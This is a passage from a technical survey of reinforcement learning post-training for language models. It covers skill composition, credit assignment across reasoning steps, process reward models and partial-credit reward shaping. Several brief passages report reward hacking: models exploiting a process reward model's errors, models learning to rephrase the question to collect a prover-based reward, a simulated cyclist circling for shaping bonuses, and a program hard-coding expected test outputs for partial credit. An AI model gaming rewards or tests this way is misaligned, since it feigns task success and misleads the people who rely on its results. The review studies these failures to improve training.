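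He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training more systematically in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Their tasks involve data structures, which are ways of organising information in a program. A part task requires one operation, such as inserting a number into a list. A whole task requires a sequence of operations, and the model is rewarded only for the final result. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on either part tasks or whole tasks for the same number of training steps.

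Training on whole tasks improved the whole tasks and also largely preserved or improved performance on the parts. Training on parts improved the parts but transferred poorly to the whole:

- When the whole task repeated a single operation, part training helped slightly.
- When it mixed insertions and deletions, part training helped little or not at all.
- When the model had to work through separate branches and then merge the results, accuracy after part training fell to nearly zero on larger problems, although accuracy on the parts was close to perfect.

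He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound:

failure rate on the whole ≤ coverage factor × error rate on the parts.

The coverage factor is at least the number of operations, and it is larger if the whole task leads to situations that are rare in part training. With a 1 percent error rate and 30 operations, the bound allows a 30 percent failure rate even if part training covers every situation in the right proportion. If merging never occurs in part training, the bound gives no guarantee. Transfer from the whole task to its parts is easier. If a wrong first step ruins the whole answer, a model that rarely fails the whole task must rarely fail its first step.

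The comparison may favour whole tasks somewhat, because the model practises the operations several times in each one. But extra practice cannot explain the merging result, where the model had almost nothing left to learn about the parts. A small test on requests that needed one or several software tools showed the same pattern.

### Which combinations come first

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number puzzle Countdown to distinguish longer combinations from new ones. They trained models on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on longer puzzles. Within 32 attempts, a model with 1.5 billion parameters found an answer 68 percent of the time on puzzles with five numbers and 41 percent of the time on puzzles with six.

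The researchers also removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including four-number versions such as A/B + C + D. The model learned to use these patterns anyway, starting with the three-number form. The base model could already write such expressions, but it very rarely used them on the right puzzles, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. RL therefore taught the model when to use a pattern it could already write.

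The order in which models learned the patterns depended on their structure. The table shows how often a 1.5-billion-parameter model's expressions were correct when the last operation was a division.

| Structure | Example | Correct when used |
|---|---|---|
| balanced | (A + B) / (C + D) | 88% |
| complex part first | (A + B − C) / D | 77% |
| complex part last | A / (B − C/D) | 61% |

The last two structures need the same number of nested steps. But to write A / (B − C/D), the model must commit to dividing A before writing the expression that makes the division useful. Park and colleagues think this need to look ahead causes the difficulty. Supervised training on the same task produced a different order, which suggests the order depends on RL as well as on the puzzles.

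They found a weaker sign of the same pattern in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes computer-checked proofs. Proofs whose second part was much longer than the first made up 35 percent of its supervised training data but 29 percent of its output after RL. The pre-RL model was not available, so RL may not have caused the difference.

### Making problems harder by joining them

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead used combination to address training problems that had become too easy. During RL on 12,000 mathematics problems, the share that a model solved on every attempt rose from almost zero to about 75 percent, and those problems no longer produced updates.

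Xu and colleagues joined pairs of problems so that the second depended on the first. For example, suppose the first answer is 7 and the second problem contains the number 1. The new problem calls the first answer X and replaces the 1 with Y, where Y is 6 less than X. The final answer is the same as the second problem's original answer, so grading requires no new answers.

The researchers tested a model with 4 billion parameters on six benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. The first four rows below use training sets of the same size.

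| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| original problems | 28.1 |
| linked pairs | 30.3 |
| the same pairs, placed side by side without a link | 24.8 |
| linked pairs, with the intermediate value given | 28.0 |
| original problems, then a larger set of linked pairs, then linked triples | 36.4 |

The gain disappeared when the prompt gave the intermediate value, so the model benefited from having to find that value and use it. The larger gain in the last row may partly reflect extra training, because each stage continued from the one before. Starting directly with linked triples gave 29.8, slightly less than linked pairs. A 30-billion-parameter model gained about 10 points from linked pairs, but ordinary RL had left it scoring well below a 14-billion-parameter model, so it had more room to improve than usual.

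Linking the problems also made the final answer a good check on the first half. Only 0.43 percent of the attempts that Xu and colleagues analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate value, which would be less than 1 percent of the successes if half of the attempts succeeded. Reward for the final answer therefore almost always went to attempts with a correct first half, and the model became steadily better at finding the intermediate value. But an attempt that got the first half right and then made a mistake still received no reward.

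### When RL did not teach combination

Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that their result conflicts with that of Yuan and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on an unfamiliar arithmetic with 11 numbers, each replaced by an arbitrary symbol. The model first learned from worked examples to solve single problems. They then used RL to train it on chains of three to five problems, where each problem after the first used the previous answer.

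When the worked examples included chains of two problems, RL greatly improved accuracy on the longer chains. Without those two-problem chains, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the problems separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL can extend a model's ability to combine skills but does not create that ability from scratch.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. Some problems give the starting number and ask for the result, and others do the reverse. A model that had learned only the method suited to the first kind scored 11 percent on longer problems of the second kind, both before and after RL. Guessing among the 11 possible answers would score about 9 percent. The model therefore earned some reward, but probably mostly for lucky guesses, and rewarding those does not teach a better method. When the worked examples had shown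 both methods, RL quickly taught the model which one to use, and accuracy rose above 95 percent.

| Study | Problems in RL | Earlier examples of combination | Did RL improve combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | single functions | none for these functions | hardly |
| Yuan and colleagues | pairs of functions | none for these functions | yes |
| He and colleagues | single operations | not controlled | little or not at all |
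| He and colleagues | sequences of operations | not controlled | yes |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | chains of 3 to 5 problems | chains of 2 | yes |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | chains of 3 to 5 problems | none | no |

Much of the disagreement could come from the length of the shortest combinations used in RL. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three. Suppose a model solves each part 90 percent of the time but passes a result correctly to the next part only 1 percent of the time. It would then solve 0.8 percent of pairs and 0.007 percent of chains of three. In groups of eight attempts, about one group in 16 would contain a success on a pair, compared with one in 1,700 on a chain of three. RL needs a certain number of groups with a success before a rare skill becomes common, and pairs would supply them about a hundred times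 faster. Worked examples of two-part chains would also help, by raising the chance that the model passes on a result.

The models also differed before RL began. Yuan and colleagues' model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already solved about 5 percent of three-function combinations, so it had some ability to combine functions. It is also over five times as large as the model in the arithmetic study, and it had probably seen many expressions like f(g(x)) in ordinary code. The arithmetic model had just trained for 20 passes on worked examples that each ended after one problem, which may have taught it to stop after one. Abdulsalam and colleagues likewise found that models reliably discovered shortcuts during RL only if they had seen several replacements in a row before RL.

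Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not report a run that added two-part chains to the RL problems while leaving them out of the worked examples. If that run succeeded, the missing step in difficulty would explain their negative result. If it failed even though the model occasionally solved two-part chains, their conclusion that RL cannot teach combination from scratch would be much stronger.

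## How is credit divided among the steps of one attempt?

In Xu and colleagues' linked problems, an attempt that solved the first half and then made a mistake received no reward. When an attempt succeeds, even the steps that contributed nothing share the reward. The credit assignment problem is working out which steps deserve it.

### One attempt, step by step

Suppose a model has to add up the odd numbers from 1 to 99, and it gets the right answer, 2,500, in 40 percent of its attempts. Half of the attempts start by pairing the numbers, and 70 percent of those succeed, compared with 10 percent of the rest. The table follows one successful attempt, using made-up success rates.

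| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Push from outcome reward | Change in the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 + 99, 3 + 97 and so on make 25 pairs of 100." | 0.70 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| "Odd numbers are not divisible by 2." | 0.70 | +0.6 | 0 |
| "25 × 100 = 250." | 0.20 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| "That is too small. It should be 2,500." | 0.90 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| "The answer is 2,500." | 1.00 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

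The attempt gets a reward of 1 and the average reward is 0.4, so its advantage is 0.6 before GRPO divides by the spread. With outcome reward, every step gets this same advantage, including the useless remark and the slip. If the model had written 2,050 on the last line, every step would have received −0.4, including the pairing and the correction.

The value of a point in the attempt is the chance of success from there. The last column shows each step's credit, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. These credits add up to 0.6, the advantage of the whole attempt. The slip and its correction together receive 0.2, the same as going straight from 0.70 to 0.90.

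Outcome reward can still separate the steps over many attempts. In 100 attempts, about 50 start with the pairing. Of these, 35 succeed and get +0.6, while 15 fail and get −0.4, for an average of +0.3. The other 50 average −0.3, so the pairing becomes more likely. The remark about divisibility also averages +0.3, but so do its alternatives at that point. Reinforcing them all equally changes nothing, because their probabilities must add up to 1. The slip averages −0.2, which is worse than its alternatives, so it becomes less likely.

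This averaging takes many samples when a step has little effect on success. Suppose attempts succeed 60 percent of the time after one step and 40 percent after another. For that difference to be two standard errors, each step has to be sampled in about 50 attempts. If the rates are 42 and 40 percent, each needs about 4,800. Small effects are common. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found in *VinePPO* that most steps in a model's solutions to competition maths problems hardly changed its chance of success. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn in *InT* that the noise can overwhelm the signal in attempts with hundreds of steps.

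### Learned value functions

PPO's extra network, called the critic, predicts the value of each point in an attempt. The critic's loss is the average of (predicted value − final reward)². With V for the prediction, the change at step t is

δₜ = V(after step t) − V(before step t),

with the actual reward in place of V after the last step. PPO then credits the step with

δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …,

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the step gets only its own change, so everything depends on the critic. At λ = 1, the terms add up to the final reward minus the value before the step. The pairing would then get −0.4 in a failed attempt, exactly as it does under plain outcome reward.

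The critic takes a lot of memory, about 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Its predictions can also be inaccurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared one critic's predictions with nearly exact values, which they got by running 256 new attempts from each point. The predictions were within 0.05 of these values at most about 65 percent of the time. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

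Yet the critics' predictions in these experiments explained 70 to 90 percent of the variation in rewards. A critic could achieve that largely by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, without identifying which steps help. An error of 0.1 in a critic's estimate hardly matters for predicting the outcome of an attempt, but it is five times the effect of a step that raises the expected reward by 0.02.

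### Fresh attempts from an intermediate point

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with sampling. A language model can restart from any point in its own answer by reading the text so far, so VinePPO runs K fresh attempts from there and uses

value ≈ number of successes / K.

With their usual K of 9, the typical error can be as large as 0.17 for one value and 0.24 for the difference between two, which is more than most steps are worth. But these errors average out to zero over many updates, whereas a critic can be wrong in the same direction every time.

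VinePPO needs about 180 extra attempts to divide credit among the steps of a 20-step attempt. Each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model, and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time on the larger model and one-third on the smaller, because it needed far fewer updates. It can't credit any step if all the extra attempts fail, as happened on the hard graphs. It also has to restart from earlier points in the attempt, which may be impossible if an agent has already changed something on a live website.

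Neither way of assigning credit changes what training reinforces on average. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that crediting each step with the change in the model's own chance of success gives the same expected update as outcome reward. Better estimates of that chance only reduce the noise in the update. In the earlier two-part example, the right method would still be reinforced only slightly on average while the model can rarely carry it out.

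### Judging whether a step is correct

A process reward model scores each step of an attempt, usually for correctness. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) trains one with the standard classification loss, which for a single step is

−[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)],

where s is the model's score and y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. An early success for this approach came in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), where a model trained on step labels was better at choosing the best of 500 solutions than models trained on outcomes. That experiment tested the selection of finished answers, not RL.

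Labelling the steps is the main expense. To avoid paying people to do it, many projects run several continuations from each step and use the share that succeed as its label. Some save computation on failed attempts by labelling every step before the first error as correct and the rest as wrong, according to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025). If the first error is "25 × 100 = 250", this method also labels a later step that corrects it as wrong. *Beyond the First Error* avoids this by having a reasoning model judge each step.

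*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three sources of labels by testing how well models trained on them found wrong steps. Human labels gave the best results with the least data, and a language model's judgements came second. Labels from continuations gave the worst results, despite the largest dataset.

In RL, the model being trained can also learn to exploit a process reward model's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that this can raise scores without improving the reasoning. Setlur and colleagues noted in 2024 that automatically labelled process rewards had so far improved on outcome rewards by only 1 or 2 percent.

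### Correct steps and helpful steps

A correct step doesn't always make success more likely. The remark that odd numbers are not divisible by 2 is correct but doesn't affect the model's chance of success. Adding the numbers one at a time is also a correct method, but it requires 49 correct additions. If the model gets each one right 95 percent of the time, choosing this method lowers its chance of success from the original 40 percent to 8 percent. A wrong step can help, for example if a bad guess prompts the model to check its method. Setlur and colleagues likewise argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find the answer.

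Labels from continuations measure how helpful a step is. A mistake that the model usually repairs gets a high score, and a correct step in a problem that the model can rarely finish gets a low one. This probably explains why these labels are poor training data for finding mistakes.

Yang and colleagues found a case where correct steps did not help. They took problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times in a row and had a model mark the first error in the failed attempts. New attempts that continued from the steps before the error succeeded 0.073 percent of the time, compared with 0.098 percent for new attempts that started from scratch.

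The choice of standard strongly affects whether a half-finished skill is reinforced. Rewarding a step for being correct can reinforce the first half of the skill even if the model never manages the second. Rewarding a step for how much it changes the model's own chance of success reinforces the first half only to the extent that the model can already do the second. By this measure, the pairing earns almost no reward while the model can't multiply, but earns much more once it can.

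### A planning task that needs both

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares outcome and process rewards for a small transformer trained to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. Part of its theory concerns Q-learning, which learns a score for every possible next move, equal to the reward for that move plus the best score available afterwards.

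The outcome reward was 1 for reaching the target by a valid path. The process reward was 1 for reaching the target by any path, minus 1 for each move between nodes that were not connected. Wang and colleagues prove that, with the outcome reward, stable scores cannot distinguish between moves, because every move that doesn't reach the target directly gets the same score. With the process reward, the scores settle at

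score = connected + reachable − 1,

where "connected" is 1 if the move follows a real connection and "reachable" is 1 if the target can be reached from the next node. A valid move toward the target scores 1, a valid move into a dead end scores 0, and an invalid move into a dead end scores −1. "Connected" is a test of correctness and "reachable" of helpfulness, and only a move that passes both gets the top score.

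In experiments, Q-learning's accuracy fell to almost zero with the outcome reward. With the process reward, it did about as well as the policy-gradient method on the training pairs and much better on new ones. But the policy-gradient method learned valid paths from the outcome reward alone, so outcome rewards don't always cause this collapse. The theory assumes that the scores depend only on the current node and the target, and that training keeps trying every move.

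### Rewarding progress under another model

Setlur and colleagues reward steps that make success more likely for a different model, the prover. A step's effective reward is

Q + α × (prover's chance after the step − prover's chance before it),

where Q is the trained model's own chance of success after the step and α sets the weight of the second term. The prover may be able to finish a solution that the trained model can't, so this method can reinforce the first half of a skill before the model has the second half.

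The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. One option is to let the model itself make K attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table shows how much credit two helpful steps would get.

| Effect on the model's own chance | Credit with K = 1 | Credit with K = 4 | Credit with K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
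| from 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| from 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00001 |

A strong prover reveals progress on problems that the model can barely solve. On easier problems, it succeeds from almost any point in the attempt, so individual steps barely change its chance of success. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step for a strong prover's chance of success after that step, instead of the change in that chance. The trained models learned only to rephrase the question, which earned reward because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

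To avoid running the prover during RL, the researchers trained a network to predict the prover's progress, using many continuations of partial solutions as data. RL with this network gave Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters over 7 percent higher accuracy on competition maths than RL with an outcome reward model, and needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both, even though both soon outperformed it during training. A capable prover can still be a poor match for the model being trained, as may have happened on the hard graphs.

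### Good steps in failed attempts

Suppose again that the model pairs the numbers but ends with 2,050. The methods treat the pairing very differently.

| Source of credit | What the pairing gets |
|---|---|
| outcome reward | −0.4 |
| accurate critic, λ = 0 | +0.3 |
| accurate critic, λ = 1 | −0.4 |
| nine fresh attempts from each point | +0.3 on average, with a typical error of 0.22 |
| process reward model for correctness | a high score |
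| progress under a prover | a bonus if the pairing helps the prover |

Most training attempts at hard problems fail. Yang and colleagues report that at the start of RL on olympiad-level problems, more than 80 percent of groups of attempts contained no success. Failed attempts often begin well, with over 60 percent of first errors coming after the 50th step.

Their method repairs the attempt instead of scoring it. The model compares its failed attempt with a reference solution, finds the first error and writes a single replacement step. On problems the model had failed 128 times, it succeeded 1.56 percent of the time when continuing from the replacement step, compared with 0.07 percent when continuing from the error. Replacements written without the reference solution raised the success rate to only 0.17 percent, so most of the benefit depended on having that solution.

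Yang and colleagues then used supervised training to teach the model the correct opening and the replacement step, which directly reinforces the good part of a failed attempt. After further RL, accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, was nearly 14 percent higher than the original model's. *Recycling Failures* (2026) also reuses failed attempts, but uses a process reward model to find the wrong step.

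### Long agent tasks

Agents that search the web or edit software may take dozens of actions before they get a reward. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary PPO critics on simulated household chores and online shopping. The critics ranked alternative actions less accurately at steps further from the end of the task, and far from the end their rankings were close to random. In the maths experiments, the critic's errors instead grew toward the end of a solution. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so it is hard to say in general where a critic will fail.

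Liu and colleagues gave the critic a second output, which predicts whether the task will succeed. An action earns extra credit based on how this prediction changes over the following steps. They multiply this extra credit by a reliability weight between 0 and 1, which falls to zero when the predictions are no better than always guessing the average success rate.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, did without a critic. After each search or page visit, they measured how much probability a frozen copy of the starting model gave to the known right answer. If d is the average negative log-probability per token of that answer, plus a small constant, an action's basic credit is

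log(d before / d after).

An action that halves d gets a credit of about 0.69, however large d was, and a redundant search gets none. Each action also gets some of the credit for the next two, because a search may help only once the agent opens one of the results.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, kept a learned critic and used only one attempt per problem. To train the critic more carefully, they pretrained it on a large dataset, updated it twice for every update of the model and froze its attention layers. This method was also used to train GLM-5.2, a public model with 750 billion parameters.

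The table compares these methods with GRPO and with the best competing RL method in each study, as percentages.

| Method and starting model | Test | GRPO | Best competitor | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| success-predicting critic, Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld (household chores) | 77.6 | 94.5 | 97.4 |
| same | ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 49.1 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| same | WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1 | 79.7 | 83.8 |
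| answer probability, Qwen3-4B | BrowseComp-Plus (document search) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| answer probability, Qwen3-30B | BrowseComp-Plus | 36.4 | 39.7 | 42.6 |
| pretrained critic, Qwen3-30B | SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 27.0 | 27.0 | 29.8 |

These methods sometimes beat GRPO by a large margin, but they beat the best competing method by 2 to 6 points. Some of the gains may also come from something other than what the methods are named for. On BFCL-v4, a test of tool use, Liu and colleagues' full method scored 51.75 and ordinary PPO scored 36.25. The method still scored 46.25 without the extra credit for success, so much of the improvement probably came from training a better critic.

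Too much step credit can hurt performance. Tao and colleagues found that giving it a very large weight lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score from 35.6 to 31.1, and that sharing it over too many later actions lowered the score to 28.9, below GRPO's. Each result comes from a single training run. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that step credit can mislead because the observed result of an action also depends on later actions and on chance events in the environment. Its method reduces step credit when this noise dominates, which improved results in all three simulated environments in the table.

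Even these methods often discourage good steps in failed attempts. In the earlier group of eight attempts with two successes, each failed attempt had an advantage of about −0.6. Tao and colleagues weight step credit at 0.2, so a search with a credit of 0.69 adds only about 0.14 and its total stays negative. If all eight attempts fail, the outcome part is zero and useful searches are reinforced, because the method has access to the right answer. Hou and colleagues use a λ so close to 1 that the first token of a failed attempt still receives about half of the penalty for a mistake at the very end.

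Researchers also disagree about whether a good critic is necessary. Hou and colleagues found that pretraining the critic was essential, and *Li²SAO* (2026) traces the problem with skipping this step to the untrained critic's early errors, which feed directly into the advantages. But *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) scaled training with one attempt per problem to long runs and large models without a critic. It did this partly by limiting the influence of long failed attempts, which would otherwise produce too much negative feedback.

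## When does rewarding a partly correct answer help, and when does it trap training?

The simplest way to reinforce a half-finished skill is to give partly correct answers some of the reward. This partial reward depends on what an attempt achieves, not on how it proceeds, which is what a process reward model scores. In the two-part example, half credit for each part made the early push 50 times larger. But the model may get stuck earning only half credit.

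### Simpler functions as stepping stones

The best-known evidence for partial reward comes from biologists who tested Darwin's answer about the eye with self-copying computer programs. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) let the programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for the energy they needed to run. The first program had 50 instructions and could only copy itself.

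The researchers wanted to know whether these programs would evolve a function called EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs 1 wherever they match and 0 elsewhere. A program earned the reward for EQU only if all 32 bits were correct. The only logical instruction available was "nand" (not both), and EQU requires at least five of these, arranged correctly among other instructions. The shortest version the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

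Programs also earned energy for performing eight simpler functions. The easiest two doubled a program's energy supply, the others multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then removed some of the rewards for simpler functions.

| Functions that earned energy | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| all nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
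| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried an average of about 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million. No particular simpler function was necessary, since EQU evolved at least once no matter which one or two the researchers left unrewarded. Similarly, a network can learn a staircase function with some steps missing, as long as no remaining jump is too large.

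The simpler functions helped because EQU reused their parts. In one closely studied population, the first program to compute EQU had 60 instructions, 35 of which were needed for EQU. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for simpler functions. Rewarding the simpler functions had therefore preserved many of the instructions that EQU required.

This experiment used selection on random mutations rather than gradient descent, and a population can take steps that go against the gradient. In the same population, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's rate of reproduction by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the successful program, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation of this kind.

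The rewards also worked differently from those in most language-model training. One program could perform several functions and collect energy for all of them. A language model gives one answer per attempt, so making a half-right answer more likely leaves less probability for a right one.

### Bonuses that cancel out

RL researchers call extra rewards for progress "shaping", and they learned early that a model can exploit them. In the 1990s, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, because it was rewarded for the part of each lap that led toward the goal and not penalized for the part that led away.

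Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe from this. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the bonuses over a whole attempt add up to

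[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

= Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of all the situations between the first and last cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of every attempt, the bonuses total −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt from the same start, so they can't change which behaviour earns the most. The cyclist would gain 5 for riding five metres closer and lose 5 for riding five metres away. In lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the same idea appears as a rule that the bonuses around any cycle must add up to zero.

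Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other kind of bonus may change which behaviour is best, except one that only rescales the original reward.

This safety also means that a failed attempt that made a lot of progress gets the same total reward as one that made none. The bonuses would have no effect on ordinary GRPO, because they change the total reward of every attempt in a group by the same amount. They can help methods that credit each step separately. In Q-learning, for example, they have the same effect as adding the potentials to the starting value estimates.

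Half credit differs from this kind of bonus because the model keeps it even when the attempt fails. If a half-right answer earns 0.5 and a right one earns 1, the right answer is still the best choice, but training may take a very long time to reach it. Shang and colleagues point out that even a reward that ranks all behaviours correctly can slow training, and a reward with some rankings wrong can speed it up.

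### How a half-right answer crowds out the right one

Shang and colleagues studied a simplified model that gives each possible answer a score and makes the answer's probability proportional to e^score. Suppose that changing one answer's score leaves the other scores alone. Raising the score by a tiny amount ε increases that answer's share by ε times its probability. The shares must still add up to 1, so the same amount comes off all the answers in proportion to their probabilities. The model gains the answer's reward on the amount added and loses the average reward on the amount removed, which gives

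push on an answer's score = its probability × (its reward − the average reward).

Suppose a model's answers to a problem are usually wrong, sometimes half-right and very rarely right. The average reward is 0.0505.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | 0.900 | 0 | −0.0505 | −0.0455 |
| half-right | 0.099 | 0.5 | 0.4495 | 0.0445 |
| right | 0.001 | 1 | 0.9495 | 0.00095 |

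The right answer has about twice the advantage of the half-right one, but the half-right answer is 99 times as likely, so it contributes about 47 times as much to the expected training update.

With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the half-right answer reaches a probability of 50 percent after about 13 units of time and 99 percent after about 120. The right answer's probability first rises from 0.1 to about 0.17 percent, because the wrong answer is losing probability, then falls to about 0.008 percent as the half-right answer takes over. At that point, 99.6 percent of groups of 16 attempts would contain only half-right answers and would produce no update.

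Training eventually settles on the right answer, because that answer still has the highest reward. The table shows how long this takes under different reward schemes.

| Reward for the half-right answer | Time until the right answer reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| none | about 580 |
| 0.5 throughout | about 28,000 |
| 0.5 until the half-right answer reaches 50%, then none | about 410 |
| 0.5 until the half-right answer reaches 99%, then none | about 1,550 |

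Training takes almost 50 times as long with permanent half credit as with none. Temporary half credit can speed training up slightly, but only if the designer withdraws it early enough. These times assume exact gradients, which favour training without half credit. In real RL, only about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 answers would contain a right one at the start, so a model might learn nothing in a short run without half credit.

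Shang and colleagues proved that half credit can delay training by an arbitrarily long time if the right answer is rare enough at the start. Their theorem assumes the following:

- There is one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers, and changing one answer's score doesn't affect the others.
- Training uses exact gradients and very small steps.
- One answer is right, one is mediocre with a positive reward, and all the others have the same reward of zero or less.
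- The right answer starts out rare, and the bad answers together start with at most 10 percent of the probability, so the mediocre answer starts with most of it.

If the right answer starts with probability p, training takes at least a constant times 1/p^(14/13) with the mediocre reward and at most a constant times 1/p without it. The difference between these times can be arbitrarily large, but the ratio between the two bounds grows slowly. Making the right answer a million times rarer only roughly triples it. The slowdown grows faster in the three-answer example, which starts outside the theorem's conditions. There, halving the right answer's starting probability roughly doubles the time without half credit and quadruples the time with it.

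Half credit makes the rewards vary more at first, but the variation disappears later, when almost every answer earns 0.5. This cause is different from the one Razin and colleagues identified, where rewards barely vary and the gradient is tiny from the start.

### When learning part of the answer helps with the rest

Real models don't have a separate score for each answer. The same weights produce all of them, so reinforcing one answer can make another more or less likely. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each answer a list of features and measuring how much the lists overlap. If the lists for the right and half-right answers both have length 1, and the wrong answer shares nothing with either, the push on the right answer in the example becomes

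0.00095 + 0.0445 × overlap.

An overlap of only 0.1 makes the push almost six times as large. An overlap of −0.1 makes the push negative, so reinforcing the half-right answer lowers the right answer's score.

A positive overlap does not always prevent the long stall. Once the average reward passes 0.5, the half-right answer's advantage becomes negative, and the overlap starts to pull the right answer down too. Shang and colleagues proved that training still avoids the stall when the overlap is larger than the squared length of the half-right answer's list and smaller than that of the right answer's list. Roughly, this means the right answer has the same features as the half-right answer, but more strongly. If the overlap is high enough, the model may need partial reward to succeed at all, because penalising the half-right answer would also hold back the right one.

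A negative overlap makes the stall longer. From some starting points, the model never improves on the mediocre answer, even though some weights would make it give the right answer almost every time.

Partial reward therefore helps mainly when learning the partial answer also makes the full answer more likely. In the earlier two-part example, each part has its own parameter, so raising the chance of the right method from 1 to 50 percent makes complete success 50 times as likely. The evolving programs also largely met this condition, because EQU reused instructions from the simpler functions. But in the three-answer example, some of the probability that the half-right answer gains comes from the right answer.

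The same partial score can help training or trap it. Suppose a model must write a program that passes ten tests, and two of its attempts each pass five. One handles ordinary inputs correctly but fails on unusual ones. The other contains a stored list of five expected outputs. Both get half credit, but only the first is a good start on the full program. Training on easier tasks carries the same risk. One model that practiced on graphs with two branches learned a habit that failed on graphs with ten.

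### Two instructions at once

Shang and colleagues tested partial reward on Qwen3-1.7B, a small public language model. They added the same two instructions, such as starting the response with a verb, to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. They then trained the model with GRPO under one of two reward schemes. One gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

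| Starting chances of following the two instructions | Half credit for each | Reward only for both |
|---|---|---|
| similar | learned both | learned both |
| far apart, in the main experiment | learned only the easier one | learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest |
| far apart, with some other pairs | learned both | learned both with some pairs and failed with others |

In the main experiment, the strict reward could therefore teach the model to follow both instructions, but only if enough early attempts happened to follow both. Half credit reliably taught it to follow one of them. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, also got stuck on the easier instruction under half credit when their starting chances of following each instruction were far apart.

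GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group's mean and spread. Once every attempt follows the easier instruction, rewards of 0.5 and 1 therefore give the same advantages, and so the same updates, as rewards of 0 and 1. If the model still doesn't learn the harder instruction, it must be following that instruction too rarely by then. This suggests the damage happened earlier, when training on the easier instruction may have made the harder one less likely, as in the three-answer example.

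The last row of the table shows that a large gap in difficulty doesn't always cause a stall. It is unclear how common each outcome is, because the researchers chose pairs of instructions to illustrate the different patterns.

Shang and colleagues also cite work by Sun, Cao and colleagues, who started with partial rewards and later switched to a strict one. When the model almost never produced a fully correct answer, this worked better than using the strict reward from the start. In the three-answer example, switching helped only if it happened before the half-right answer became dominant.

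### Paying for progress along a reference solution

Basing partial credit on a known solution is one way to make it lead toward the full answer. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) break a reference solution into intermediate results, such as the lemmas in a proof. They divide each attempt into segments and reward each segment for the number of new results it reaches. The model can reach a result by any route, so it doesn't have to copy the reference solution.

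A model might find a better solution that skips some of these results. So that this isn't penalised, an attempt that reaches a later result also gets credit for everything leading up to it, and it gets all the points if and only if it reaches the final answer. Fu and colleagues prove that if some policy always solves the problem, exactly the same policies are best under this reward as under outcome reward.

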